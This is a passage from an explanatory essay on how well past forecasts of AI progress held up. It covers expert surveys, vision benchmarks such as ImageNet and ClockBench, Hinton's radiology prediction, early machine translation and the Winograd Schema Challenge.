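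The 2023 survey also asked respondents to name an occupation that would be among the last to become fully automatable. Grace and colleagues sorted the answers into standard categories. Computer and mathematical work was the most common, with 91 answers, followed by science with 77, then health care, management, and the arts and media. This is almost the reverse of Erdil's order, which puts software and mathematics early. One possible reason is that the respondents do computer and mathematical work themselves, so they know in detail how it goes wrong and probably know much less about what makes other work, such as wiring a house, difficult.

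The 2016 respondents broadly predicted language tasks too late and physical tasks too early, but the language errors were small. On the averaged curves, they predicted essays and simple Python programs about three years too late. The large errors were in mathematics, where their predictions were decades too late.

Laundry is the main evidence that researchers' forecasts for physical tasks were too early. Il Post still counted it as beyond robots in March 2026, four years after the forecast date. The average forecast dates for truck driving and the five-kilometre run have not arrived yet. The forecast date for LEGO was 2024 or 2026, depending on which of two methods is used to combine the answers.

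Respondents were also too early on some computer games, where a lack of motors or sensors can't explain the delay. In 2016 they expected AI to beat the best players of Angry Birds, a game about knocking down towers with a catapult, within three years. Alexander found that it still hadn't happened in 2023. The question was whether a top laboratory could do the task if it chose to, and perhaps none with enough resources was interested. That explanation is much weaker for laundry, since a robot that folded it well would have plenty of buyers.

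### A good score in 2016 and a bad one in 2022

In *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 "Expert Survey on Progress in AI"*, Levermore (2023) judged that AI had achieved 10 of the 32 tasks by February 2023. He estimated that the respondents' probabilities implied about 9. AI had progressed faster than they expected in writing text and code, and more slowly in games and robotics.

He also gave the forecasts a Brier score, which measures how far a set of probabilities is from what happened:

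*B* = (1/*N*) Σ (*p* − *o*)²

Here *N* is the number of forecasts, *p* is the probability given to an event, and *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always says 50 per cent scores 0.25. The respondents scored 0.19, which Levermore later revised to 0.21. They would have scored 0.26 if their predicted times for every task had been one and a half times as long, and 0.29 if those times had been shorter by the same factor.

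Levermore shuffled the dates among the tasks at random and got a much worse score, 0.31 instead of the original 0.19, though this was only one shuffle. So the respondents seem to have known something about which tasks would come first. Their forecast that mathematics was far off still looked correct in early 2023, but a new score would have to count it as a mistake.

Alexander was even more impressed by the 2016 survey at first. By his count, the respondents were too early on six tasks and too late on six, and he called their accuracy "mind-boggling". His best example was the history essay, which they had forecast for 2023, the year he says AI achieved it. But that match depends on how one combines the answers, and the 2016 paper's own summary gives 2026.

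The same method gave a very poor result for 2022. By 2023 AI had achieved nine of the tasks, all earlier than the median forecast. For eight of them, respondents had given less than a 10 per cent chance of success that early. AI had achieved some of the tasks before the survey took place. The poker program Pluribus, for example, had beaten leading players in 2019, and the judges who assessed the tasks agreed that this met the survey's standard of playing well enough to win the World Series of Poker. The 2022 respondents expected AI to reach that standard in 2027.

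Respondents might have assumed that a survey wouldn't ask about something AI could already do. That problem doesn't affect five other tasks, which ChatGPT was the first to achieve, about three months after the survey closed. Respondents had expected those five to take between four and ten years. Across all the tasks, the correlation between the order respondents expected and the order in which AI achieved them was only 0.1 to 0.2.

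Alexander suspects that many respondents weren't really forecasting. Someone who thinks a task is hard but possible, and wants to sound supportive of those working on it, might say "six years" in any year. If the task is solved in 2023, that answer is nearly right when given in 2016 but five years too late when given in 2022. His comparison of the two surveys partly fits this idea. Over the six years between them, the median forecast date moved three years later. It would not have moved if respondents had fixed dates in mind and learned nothing new, and it would have moved the full six years if they had said "six years" both times.

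Another sign of guesswork in his table is that 15 of the 32 median answers in 2016 were exactly ten years away, and 16 of the 32 in 2022 were exactly five years away. As a result, poker, laundry and the Putnam competition all had a forecast of 2027, although AI had already mastered poker, and laundry and the Putnam have almost nothing in common. The 2027 median for laundry probably reflects a sense of "fairly soon" rather than a considered estimate of how quickly robots' hands are improving.

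People who practise forecasting may do better, though AI is hard for them too. Alexander cites an analysis of 1,373 yes-or-no questions on Metaculus, a site that scores its users' predictions. The site's forecasts beat a simple formula based on how often similar events had happened before, but by a smaller margin on the 56 AI questions than on questions in general. The smaller margin could also be because the AI questions were harder.

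### Two questions about the same event

In the surveys, researchers also estimated when machines would match people in general, and their answers depended heavily on the wording. One version of the question asked about high-level machine intelligence, the point at which "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". The other asked when machines could do the same for every occupation, which the survey called full automation of labour. Both versions told respondents to consider feasibility, not adoption.

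| Survey | Even chance of machines beating people at every task | Even chance of full automation of labour |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 |

In the 2023 survey, the forecast date for machines being able to do every occupation was 69 years later than the date for every task, and the gap was larger in both earlier rounds. This is puzzling because an occupation is largely a collection of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every job, or very nearly. Grace and colleagues don't know why the dates differ so much. The question about occupations came after questions about truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and thinking about particular jobs may have made respondents more cautious. In the preprint, they suggest that some people may count physical work when they imagine automating an occupation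 but not when they imagine automating a task. If so, the date for tasks partly leaves out physical work, which an argument from human ability would have to include.

Smaller changes in wording also affected the answers. Half of the respondents estimated how many years it would take for an event to reach a given probability, and the other half estimated its probability after a given number of years. In 2023 the first group gave machines an even chance of beating people at every task within 17 years, and the second group within 34 years. Someone with a settled view should give consistent answers to both questions. Grace and colleagues treat these effects as evidence against the accuracy of the forecasts, and average the answers to the two versions because nobody knows which version is better.

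The way researchers combine the answers can also move a date by more than a decade. For writing a *New York Times* bestseller, the 2016 answers give 2046 as the median in Alexander's table and 2049 in the original paper. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) uses a third method to compare the 2016 survey with a later one, and that method gives 2059.

### How the forecasts moved

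The date by which researchers expected machines to beat people at every task hardly changed between 2016 and 2022, then moved 13 years earlier in the 2023 survey, a little over one year later. ChatGPT's release between the 2022 and 2023 surveys probably accounts for much of the shift. The 2023 survey drew on six publication venues instead of two, but respondents from the original two gave similar answers to the rest, so the wider sample doesn't explain the shift.

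Forecasts for individual tasks changed less. From 2022 to 2023 they moved earlier for 21 of the 32 tasks and later for the other 11, and the average shift was one year earlier. But when Grace and colleagues compared 18 tasks with the 2016 survey, they found that 15 of the forecasts had moved later. The forecasts for truck drivers, surgeons and shop assistants had also moved later, while the one for AI researchers had moved earlier.

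In the named-year version of the questions, the change from 2022 to 2023 was also uneven. The expected wait fell by 2.7 years for speech transcription and by 6.1 years for a bestselling novel, both statistically significant changes. The waits for laundry, LEGO and automated truck driving changed by less than a year, and none of those changes was significant. The five-kilometre run was an exception among the physical tasks, with a statistically significant fall of 3.5 years. Respondents seem to have learned little that changed their minds about most of the physical tasks in this comparison.

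These comparisons mostly involve different people in each round. To compare the same people over time, Zhang and colleagues wrote again in 2019 to the 352 people who had answered in 2016, and could match the answers of 49 of them. As a group, these 49 had moved their date for machines beating people at every task from 2062 to 2076, although with so few people the change was not statistically significant.

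Zhang and colleagues also surveyed a new group of researchers, whose combined forecast was 2060, compared with 2058 for the 2016 survey when its answers were combined in the same way. They describe this as stability, but the new group was asked about an easier target, which should be reached sooner. The question was when machines could do more than 90 per cent of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them. Either the researchers surveyed in 2019 were more pessimistic than those surveyed in 2016, or, as the other wording effects suggest, they paid little attention to the definition.

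The new group was more optimistic about some tasks. It expected an AI-written bestseller by 2034, which was 25 years earlier than the 2016 respondents expected when both forecasts were calculated the same way. Zhang and colleagues suggest that recent progress in language models may explain the change.

### What the respondents were thinking

Surveys of this kind are good evidence of what specialists expected. Response rates were low, between 15 and 21 per cent, which could have biased the samples, but the survey teams checked whether unusually opinionated people were overrepresented and found no large effect. In 2023 only 7.6 per cent of respondents said they had thought "a great deal" about when machines would reach a high level of intelligence. Enthusiasts therefore probably didn't dominate the sample, but most of the answers came from people who had given the question limited thought.

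The respondents were also specialists in machine learning, and many had probably never built a robot. Grace and colleagues compared their 2016 result with a 2017 survey by Toby Walsh, who asked almost the same question about when machines would beat people at every task. The median forecast was 2065 among roboticists and 2061 among other AI experts, compared with 2057 in the 2016 survey. The roboticists were the most cautious, but these differences are tiny compared with the effects of how the question was worded.

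The dates don't show whether anyone was relying on the existence-proof argument. The questions used human performance as the standard, but respondents need not have based their forecasts on it. One person may have forecast laundry-folding robots for 2022 because any teenager can fold a shirt, while another may have given the same date after seeing a promising demonstration by a robot arm.

The 2023 survey came closest to asking respondents for their reasons, with a question about what had driven AI progress over the previous decade. Respondents estimated how much less progress there would have been with half as much of any one of five inputs: researchers' effort, the fall in the cost of computing, work on training data, funding, and better algorithms. They thought the falling cost of computing had mattered most and, according to the preprint, researchers' effort and better algorithms least,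 though they considered all five important. Many answered that halving an input would have made no difference or would have prevented all progress, and Grace and colleagues suspect that some of them misunderstood the question. The question also covered AI as a whole, so the answers can't show whether the people who expected laundry-folding robots by 2022 were counting on cheaper computers, better robot hands or more data.

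## Vision: people and machines tested on the same images

Vision is easier to score than most of the tasks in the surveys because a person and a program can answer the same question about the same picture. It also had one of the field's earliest deadlines. In *The Summer Vision Project* (July 1966), the mathematician Seymour Papert asked the summer workers in MIT's artificial intelligence group to spend July and August building "a significant part of a visual system".

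The program would take a camera image, separate likely objects from likely background, describe each region, and name the objects by matching them against a list of known ones. The scenes for July would contain balls, bricks and cylinders that did not overlap. Every face would have a single colour or texture, and the background would be plain. In August the group would move on to cigarette packs with writing and coloured bands, and then tools and cups.

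Papert asked for only part of a vision system, so it is a little unfair to retell this, as people often do, as a plan to solve vision in one summer. He did not offer human eyesight as a reason to expect success, and he chose the task partly because different people could write separate pieces of it. Still, the schedule makes sense only if naming a cup is a small step beyond naming a brick. Papert's description of a cylinder suggests why the step could have looked small. A cylinder has one smooth, convex face and another with four edges: a straight line, an outward curve, a second straight line and an inward curve, with opposite edges parallel. A programmer who had written that down could easily believe that a cup needed only a slightly longer description.

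The *1968–1969 Progress Report* (Minsky and Papert, 1969) still described the group's work on vision in detail, and programs that could name everyday objects in ordinary photographs were more than forty years away.

### Why a picture is not enough

A picture doesn't contain enough information to settle what is in the scene. The brightness of a point in an image is roughly the amount of light falling on the surface multiplied by the share of it that the surface reflects:

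*I* = *L* × *R*

The camera measures only *I*. A reading of 0.2 could come from a dark surface that reflects 0.2 of full light, or from a pale one that reflects 0.8 of the light in a shadow where *L* is 0.25. Size and distance are just as hard to separate. A 10-centimetre cup one metre away fills as much of the image as a one-metre barrel ten metres away.

People get round this by moving and by using what they know about cups, barrels and shadows. *An Exam for Active Observers* (Zhang, Tao and colleagues, 2026) recounts that researchers later showed that several of these problems have no unique solution for a passive observer but can be solved by one who controls the camera.

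Papert's July scenes avoided most of the difficulty. One part of the program looked for connected regions with constant surface properties, which works when every face has a single colour. On a cigarette pack, the boundary between two coloured bands can look just like the boundary between two objects. The plan was to keep adding rules that each paired a pattern with an action, but somebody would have had to write one rule for printed packs, another for shadows across printed packs, and so on through everything people know about how things look.

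### The human score on ImageNet

The alternative was to collect examples and let a program learn from them. For ImageNet, people recruited online sorted over 14 million photographs into more than 20,000 categories. From 2010 its creators ran a yearly competition with 1,000 categories and about 1.2 million training images. A program made five guesses for each test image, and the organisers counted an error if none was correct. The textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) gives the winning error rates as 28.2 per cent in 2010, 16.4 in 2012, 6.7 in 2014, 3.57 in 2015 and 2.25 in 2017. The organisers then ended the contest.

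The commonly quoted human error rate of 5.1 per cent comes from one person. According to *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014), this annotator practised on 500 images and then labelled 1,500 from the test set. His error rate was about 1.7 percentage points lower than that of GoogLeNet, the winning program of 2014. A second annotator practised on only 100 images and labelled 258. This annotator was wrong and GoogLeNet right on 24 of them, and the reverse was true on 8, so the annotator's error rate was about 6 points higher than the program's. The difference in practice probably explains why the second annotator did worse, but two people are too few to be sure.

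The two annotators labelled 204 of the same images, and both mislabelled only five of them. Counting only those five as human errors gives a rate of 2.4 per cent, half of GoogLeNet's 4.9 per cent on the same images. Machines passed people in 2014, 2015 or 2017, depending on which human error rate one uses.

In February 2015 a Microsoft team reported the first program to beat the annotator's error rate of 5.1 per cent, in *Delving Deep into Rectifiers*. The program's rate was 4.94 per cent. But the annotator's score was based on only 1,500 images and about 77 mistakes, so the true rate could easily have been a point higher or lower, which is far more than the difference between the two scores. The textbook wrongly credits a later Microsoft program, ResNet, with being the first to beat people, though ResNet's 3.57 per cent is clearly below the annotator's score.

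The Microsoft team wrote that its result did not show machines to be better than people at recognising objects in general. The annotator's mistakes came mostly from failing to tell similar categories apart and from forgetting that a category existed, even with 13 example pictures beside every class name. ImageNet has 120 breeds of dog, and a person with perfect eyesight may never have learned to tell a Norfolk terrier from a Norwich terrier. The program had trained on hundreds of pictures of each. Its worst categories included the letter opener, which it missed 49 per cent of the time.

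The labels were also a problem. For *ConvNets and ImageNet Beyond Accuracy* (2017), researchers showed paid workers pictures that a later version of ResNet had supposedly got wrong and asked whether any of its five guesses was acceptable. Counting those guesses as correct cut the program's error rate from 6.44 per cent to below 2 per cent. Seeing a program's answers probably makes people more willing to accept them, so the true rate may be somewhat higher. But many of the original "errors" were evidently disagreements with the label, and the human annotator presumably lost marks in the same way.

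### Old methods and new processors

The sharpest improvement in the competition came in 2012, with a neural network called AlexNet, built by Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton at the University of Toronto. Its error rate was 16.4 per cent, while the runner-up's was about 26 per cent.

Krizhevsky's team added several improvements to a method that dated from the 1980s. By 1989 Yann LeCun had a network of the same general type reading handwritten digits, and banks later used his networks to read cheques.

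ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs, dates from 2009. Nobody could have collected it much sooner, because the pictures came from the web and depended on millions of people owning digital cameras. But the photographs weren't enough by themselves. Entrants in the 2010 and 2011 ImageNet competitions had about as many training images as later entrants, but they used features that people had designed by hand and still got about a quarter of the test images wrong.

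AlexNet also had two graphics cards made for video games, which trained it in five or six days. *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* attributes the timing of the breakthrough to these processors, and rough arithmetic supports this. Training AlexNet took about 5 × 10^17 arithmetic operations. At one million operations a second, Moravec's figure for AI programs before 1990, training would have taken over 15,000 years. Even with the more efficient methods of 2019, it would have taken more than three centuries. At the same speed, the finished network would have taken over twenty minutes to process each photograph.

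Moravec was therefore right in the 1970s when he argued, against McCarthy, that computers were too slow to see. A brilliant programmer in 1966 might have found a method that needed less computation and that nobody has thought of since, but the methods people did find had to wait for fast enough hardware, which arrived shortly after enough data did. This is the strongest evidence in the record in favor of the forecasters who tracked computing power, although none of them predicted the 2012 result from a comparison with the human eye.

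### Matching the score but not the skill

Once programs matched the annotator, researchers began changing the pictures to find out what the networks had learned. In 2019 Robert Geirhos and colleagues made images in which shape and texture matched different objects, such as a cat's outline filled with elephant skin. They showed each image to people for a fifth of a second. Among answers that named either the shape or the texture, people named the shape 96 per cent of the time, and a standard ResNet trained on ImageNet did so only 22 per cent of the time. Fur and skin are good clues to the labels in ordinary photographs, so nothing in the competition had required the network to use shape.

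Geirhos's team reversed the preference by retraining the network on pictures whose textures they had scrambled, after which it chose shape about 81 per cent of the time. In 2023 Mostafa Dehghani and colleagues at Google reached 87 per cent with a much larger network trained on far more data.

Other tests measured the effect of distribution shift, a difference between the pictures a system learned from and those it is later tested on. Andrei Barbu and colleagues asked people to photograph household objects at odd angles, such as a chair lying on its side, and in unexpected rooms. Networks that did well on ImageNet were 40 to 45 percentage points less accurate on these pictures. Part of the drop reflects the difficulty of the pictures, since people also find objects harder to recognize from unusual angles.

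In 2020, Vaishaal Shankar and colleagues trained five people on all 1,000 ImageNet categories and tested them on the original images and on a new set that other researchers had collected by nearly the same procedure. The five did equally well on both sets, while every network did worse on the new one. Only the latest networks of 2020 matched the best of the five overall. On the 590 categories of inanimate objects, people were still ahead of the best network by 4 percentage points on the original images and 10 on the new ones. This comparison is much better than the one from 2014, and it moves the date of parity from 2015 to about 2020, and only for the original images.

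Networks also fail on adversarial images, which are altered to cause mistakes. In 2014, Ian Goodfellow and colleagues showed how to use a network's settings to calculate the faint pattern that would most increase its error when added to a photograph. In their best-known example, the pattern changed a network's answer from "panda" to "gibbon", with 99 per cent confidence, though the two pictures look identical to a person. Gamaleldin Elsayed and colleagues later found that similar patterns can also raise people's error rates if they see the image for less than a tenth of a second, but people recover when they have time to look properly.

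These experiments are old, and they tested networks that could only classify photographs. But they showed early on that an average score on one set of pictures may not reveal that a network reaches its answers in a completely different way from people.

### Clocks, ropes and eye charts

Today's leading models are language models that also accept images, and people test them by asking questions about a picture. One of the simplest questions is what time a clock shows. The Decoder's *Even the best AI models can't reliably read the clock* describes ClockBench, a test that Alek Safar launched in September 2025 with 180 clock designs. Safar allowed a margin of error that varied by clock and was wider for those with only an hour hand. The best of eleven models read 13.3 per cent of the clocks correctly, compared with 89.1 per cent for five people.

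Progress since then has been quick. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* put the best model at about 50 per cent in March 2026 and people at about 90 per cent. (Its summary gives 50.1 and 90.1, and its chart gives 50.6 and 90.7.) By mid-September, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had the top score, 66.7 per cent, according to Illingworth's *AI Has No Idea What Your Week Costs* (2026).

| Test | People | Best model | When |
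|---|---|---|---|
| ClockBench | 89.1% | 13.3% | September 2025 |
| ClockBench | 90.7% | 50.6% | March 2026 |
| ClockBench | 90.7% | 66.7% | September 2026 |
| ActiveVision, looking only | 96.1% | 10.6% | July 2026 |
| ActiveVision, writing code to help | 96.1% (without code) | 50.6% | July 2026 |

The size of the errors is more revealing than their number. Stanford HAI reports that people who misread a clock were typically out by three minutes, and the models by one to three hours. A mistake that large suggests confusion about the hands. *How AIs Fail at Reading Clocks* attributes part of the problem to the short hour hand. Models read a pointer almost perfectly when its tip reaches the labels, but accuracy drops sharply when the tip stops short and the model has to extend the line. If that is right, models will have similar trouble with pressure gauges and speedometers.

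Illingworth thinks the gap narrowed because a clock has one right answer and anyone can generate as many labelled examples as they want. That is plausible, but an experiment described by Stanford HAI suggests that more examples help mainly with similar clocks. After extra training on 5,000 artificial clock pictures, models improved on familiar styles but still failed on real photographs and on dials with distorted faces or thinner hands. This is another case of distribution shift. We can't tell from the leaderboard whether the gains of 2026 came from training on more clocks or from better vision generally.

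Zhang and colleagues designed ActiveVision, the other test in the table, to use tasks that nobody can do at a glance. One task is to follow a rope through a tangle and list the labels it passes. Another is to count the patches of cloth that match a template. The three human participants took about half a minute per picture. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored highest of the six models, but it solved only 9 of 85 items and none in 11 of the 17 kinds of task.

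Extra reasoning hardly helped. GPT-5.5 scored 2.4 per cent without it, the same as when the researchers left the picture out. Its highest reasoning setting raised the score to 10.6 per cent but cost nearly a hundred times as much per question. When models had to list items along a path, they usually went wrong within the first step or two, and no model completed a path in 18 runs of the test. When they had to count, they undercounted by more as the number of items grew.

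When models were allowed to write their own image-processing programs, the best score rose to 50.6 per cent, achieved by Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. The systems tested took 12 to 15 minutes per picture. Code worked well for measuring and comparing shapes but failed on realistic textures, and the models couldn't detect those failures. In one maze, the code classified a shadowed hedge as a path, and the model accepted a route that was visibly wrong in its own marked-up picture.

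The 85-picture test is small, its pictures came from an image generator, and it scores a count of 11 as zero when the answer is 12. *Orientation Reading by Production Vision-Language Models on Optotype Charts* (2026) reports a result that is harder to dismiss. It tested whether four commercial models could tell which way symbols like those on an optician's chart pointed. In their fast modes, GPT got 97 per cent right and Gemini got 43 per cent. Gemini gave the same answer 96 per cent of the time when asked again, so it wasn't guessing at random. Each model's errors leaned towards one direction, which for Gemini was the right.

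The newest results are better. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) gave 18 models 544 simple questions in November, some with pictures, such as how many coffee mugs have no steam rising from them. The top five models answered 96 to 98 per cent correctly on a single try, but averaged 85.8 per cent across repeated attempts at four closely related questions. Failures of visual perception accounted for 73 per cent of all wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less with those than with text. The Google DeepMind team chose questions partly because a failure would be surprising, so the percentages don't describe simple tasks in general, but they do show where models still fail.

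The people and the models were given the same pictures, so cameras can't explain any of these failures. The software falls short, and opinions differ on whether fixing it requires a new idea. In June Understanding AI's *Anthropic has caught up to OpenAI in image understanding* found that two new models could consistently solve many picture problems that the best models of 2025 had failed. But it compared their geometric reasoning with a young child's and suggested that a more fundamental change of design might be necessary. Three months later OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported that scores had risen from 0.19 to 0.84, where 1 is perfect, for transcribing printed string quartets, and from 76.9 to 92.7 per cent for finding items on a computer screen. OpenAI listed no clock test, and ActiveVision tested models that came before GPT-6. Given the past year's progress, it would be rash to say that reading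 a clock or tracing a rope is beyond present methods.

### Andrew Ng's one-second rule

In November 2016 Andrew Ng, then chief scientist of the Chinese search company Baidu, offered managers a rule of thumb in *Harvard Business Review*. He wrote that if a typical person can do a mental task with less than one second of thought, AI can probably automate it now or in the near future. The rule resembles the existence-proof argument, but it adds a time limit and covers only mental tasks. It also implies that the tasks people do quickly and effortlessly are the easiest to automate, which is the opposite of Moravec's paradox.

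There is a decent reason why the argument might work for visual tasks that take a person about a second. Neurons are slow, as Yudkowsky pointed out, so the brain has time for only a short chain of steps in a second, and a network with a hundred or so layers also passes an image through a short chain. A task that takes a person half a minute of looking, checking and looking again allows a much longer chain.

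The results of 2026 fit Ng's rule better than one might expect. The tasks in ActiveVision take people about 34 seconds, so the rule does not cover them, and the models do very badly. People recognise an object in a fraction of a second, and machines matched trained people at this on ordinary photographs about four years after Ng's article. People can tell which way a symbol points just as quickly, and the best models get about 97 per cent right, although Gemini scored 43 per cent almost ten years after the article.

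Clock reading doesn't fit Ng's rule well. Many adults can read a clock in about a second, but the best model scored only 13.3 per cent nine years after his article. Ng had warned in the article that this kind of AI needs huge amounts of data, with the right answer attached to each example, and perhaps nobody had collected enough labelled images of clocks. If so, the rule depends on what developers choose to work on as well as on how fast people are. A manager in 2016 couldn't have used it to predict that a machine would transcribe speech before it could tell the time. The rule was good advice about what to try first, but it is too vague to be proved wrong as a forecast, partly because "near future" has no date.

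### Geoffrey Hinton and the radiologists

Hinton's forecast was much easier to check. At a conference in Toronto in 2016, he said that "people should stop training radiologists now". He thought it was obvious that deep learning would do better than they did within five years, though he allowed that it might take ten. He reasoned that a program would learn from far more scans than any radiologist could see in a career, so he based his forecast on the amount of data, not on the fact that radiologists can read scans.

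He was right, and early, on one kind of test. In January 2020 Scott McKinney and colleagues at Google reported that their program had outperformed all six radiologists at reading 500 women's mammograms, the X-ray images used to look for breast cancer. As with ImageNet, this is parity on a specified set of images, and nobody acted on the program's answers.

A Swedish trial of about 106,000 women tested AI in an actual screening service. Jessie Gommers and colleagues published the full results in *The Lancet* in January 2026. The trial randomly assigned women to have their mammograms read by two radiologists in the usual way or by radiologists with help from AI. The AI scored each mammogram for risk, sent most to one radiologist and the riskiest to two, and marked suspicious areas. Radiologists with AI found 80.5 per cent of the cancers at screening, against 73.8 per cent without it, and raised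 no more false alarms. Cancers found between screenings were 12 per cent less common in the AI group, but that difference could have been chance. Earlier results from the trial showed that AI cut the radiologists' reading work by 44 per cent.

This is strong evidence that AI improves the reading of mammograms, but not that it can read them alone, because a radiologist looked at every image in both groups. The trial also didn't cover the rest of a radiologist's job. Radiologists timed in Vancouver hospitals for a study published in 2013 spent only about 36 per cent of their working time reading images. They spent the rest on things like talking to other doctors, supervising scans, carrying out procedures and teaching. If AI cut all their image reading by 44 per cent, as it cut mammogram reading in the Swedish screening programme, they would save about 16 per cent of their working week, and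 a modest rise in the number of scans would use that up.

Employment of radiologists went up. *The New York Times* reported in May 2025 that the Mayo Clinic, a large American hospital group, had more than 400 radiologists, 55 per cent more than when Hinton spoke. Deena Mousa wrote in *Works in Progress* later that year that American hospitals had offered a record 1,208 training places in radiology, and that vacancies were also at a record high. Hinton told the *Times* that he had spoken too broadly in 2016, that he had meant only image analysis, and that he thought he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction. But his advice was about training people for a job, and a doctor who ignored it and began the usual five years of training in 2017 would have qualified in 2022, in a profession that was still short of staff in 2025.

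## Language: how much text machines and children need

The famous first public demonstration of machine translation came twelve years before the summer project on vision. On 7 January 1954, at IBM's headquarters in New York, an operator who knew no Russian typed Russian sentences and a computer printed them in English. IBM had built the system with linguists from Georgetown University. According to Hutchins's *The first public demonstration of machine translation*, it had six grammar rules and a vocabulary of only 250 items, counting word stems and endings separately. The rules could, for example, reverse two words to match English word order.

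Most of the roughly sixty sentences, such as "Starch is produced by mechanical methods from potatoes", came from organic chemistry. The team picked them, so the program did not have to translate arbitrary Russian writing on chemistry.

Leon Dostert, who led Georgetown's side of the project, conceded that nobody could yet put in a Russian book and get out an English one. But he forecast that "five, perhaps three, years hence" computers might well be translating important kinds of text in several languages. Dostert had been Eisenhower's interpreter and had set up the interpreting at the Nuremberg trials, so he knew what good translators do. Yet he based his forecast on the demonstration rather than on their example, which made it another case of the first-step fallacy.

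### The box in the pen

In 1951 the philosopher Yehoshua Bar-Hillel took a post at MIT to survey the prospects for machine translation, the first appointment of its kind. By 1960 he had concluded that fully automatic, high-quality translation was impossible. His example was the sentence "The box was in the pen," from a story about a boy named John who has been looking for his toy box and finally finds it. "Pen" can mean a writing tool or an enclosure for a small child. French has a different word for each, *stylo* and *parc*, so a translator has to choose.

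Readers choose without noticing, but they need several facts to do it:

1. A toy box is bigger than a writing pen and smaller than a playpen.
2. Nothing fits inside a thing smaller than itself.
3. So John's box is in a playpen.

Grammar can't replace these facts. Replacing "box" with "ink" leaves the grammar unchanged but changes which kind of pen is meant. Bar-Hillel considered giving the program an encyclopaedia as well as a dictionary, but dismissed the idea as "utterly chimerical" because the facts people know are in a sense infinite in number. A faster computer wouldn't have helped either. One newspaper timed IBM's machine at about two and a half lines a second, but a machine a million times faster would have made the same mistake if it followed the same rules.

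Real programs had this trouble. *Language and Machines* (1966), a report by the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC), which advised the American government, printed samples from four programs that had translated the same Russian article on space biology. The Russian word *luk* means both "onion" and "bow", and two programs listed the plants in an experiment as wheat, peas and "onion/bow", leaving the reader to choose. Another translated the Russian for guinea pigs as "maritime piglets", and one translated the phrase for cells of different tissues as "cages of different fabrics".

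The government had spent about $20 million on this work in ten years. The committee printed some of the 1954 sentences for comparison and found them more readable than the new output, which shows how much careful selection had helped. In 1962, after eight years of work, the Georgetown project still needed people to correct its translations, and the corrected versions took slightly longer and cost more than human translations. In a test with physics texts, readers of uncorrected machine output were 21 per cent slower than readers of a human translation, and their comprehension was 29 per cent lower.

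ALPAC saw no "immediate or predictable prospect" of useful machine translation, and for decades it was right about translation without human correction. It also saw little need for machine translation. About 500 translators were looking for work through the federal employment service in Washington, and the service had no requests for a full-time translator.

Victor Yngve, who worked on translation at MIT, had written in 1964 that machines would translate adequately only when they could "understand" the text. He told the committee he was convinced this would happen some day, and that fast-improving computers would then make it cheap. But he was more cautious than most forecasters of his time, and called it anybody's guess how soon researchers would gain the missing knowledge.

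### Learning facts by predicting words

Bar-Hillel was right that typing in the facts by hand would not work. Doug Lenat's Cyc project, which began in 1984, spent decades entering common-sense knowledge this way without producing a general translator. But Bar-Hillel did not foresee that a program could pick up such facts while learning to predict text.

The method is simple to describe. A neural network reads a passage up to some point and gives every possible next word a probability. Training then changes the network's settings to reduce its loss:

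loss = −log₂ *p*

Here *p* is the probability that the network gave to the word that actually came next. Suppose John's story continues, "He lifted it over the bars." A network that interprets the pen as a writing pen might give "bars" a probability of 0.001, for a loss of about 10 bits. A network that interprets it as a playpen might give "bars" a probability of 0.2, for a loss of about 2.3 bits. These probabilities are invented, but they show why a network that represents the sizes of boxes and pens will predict better over billions of passages than one that doesn't.

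Almost any writing can serve as training data without labels, because the text itself contains the right answer. In 1954, hardly any text was machine-readable. Operators had to punch each text onto cards, and the *Science News Letter* said electronic translation would have no practical value until machines could read print. The web later supplied trillions of machine-readable words.

Computing power also mattered for programs that learned from text, which could not have existed without it, though it did not help programs of hand-written rules. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B, a language model released in 2024, on more than 15 trillion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The training took about 3.8 × 10^25 arithmetic operations. IBM's 1954 machine did about 16,000 additions a second and would have needed more than 70 trillion years to do that many.

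Today's models have no trouble with the box in the pen, but it is a poor test of them because so many articles about machine translation explain the answer.

### A test of common sense

In 2010 the computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed a test based on the same kind of problem, and published a fuller account with Ernest Davis and Leora Morgenstern in 2012. He named it the Winograd Schema Challenge after Terry Winograd, whose 1972 thesis contained the first example. The best-known item is "The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too large." The program has to identify what is too large. Replacing "large" with "small" changes the answer from the trophy to the suitcase.

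A program sees one sentence from each pair, chosen at random, so a trick that ignores the changed word, such as always picking the nearest noun, will be right only half the time on average. Levesque also ruled out sentences that simple word associations could settle. For example, a sentence about a racing car that passes a school bus because it was going "so fast" would be excluded, since "racing car" and "fast" often occur together. People get about 95 per cent right, and it seemed reasonable to suppose that a machine would need common sense to do the same.

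*The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, 2022) describes what happened next. The 2018 score comes from *Generalised Winograd Schema and its Contextuality* (2023).

| When | Problems | Best program |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 60 similar pronoun problems, at the only contest | 58% |
| 2018 | The 285 standard sentences | 57.1% |
| May 2019 | 273 of those sentences | 72.5% |
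| November 2019 | The same 273 | 90.1% |

The 2016 entrants mostly relied on hand-entered knowledge, which covered the published examples, but they did no better than chance on new ones. The 2019 programs were language models trained first to fill in missing words in a huge amount of ordinary text, and then on problems like those in the test. In about a year, machine accuracy rose from slightly above chance to nearly human level.

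Kocijan and Davis, who between them had helped create the test and beat it, concluded that the programs had succeeded without acquiring common sense. In a 2011 email to Davis, Douglas Hofstadter had predicted that engineers would find clever ways to solve this one kind of sentence without solving the problem of understanding. Researchers also found that word associations could settle 37 of the 273 sentences after all, such as one about a tree that falls through a roof, where "repaired" goes more naturally with the roof than the tree.

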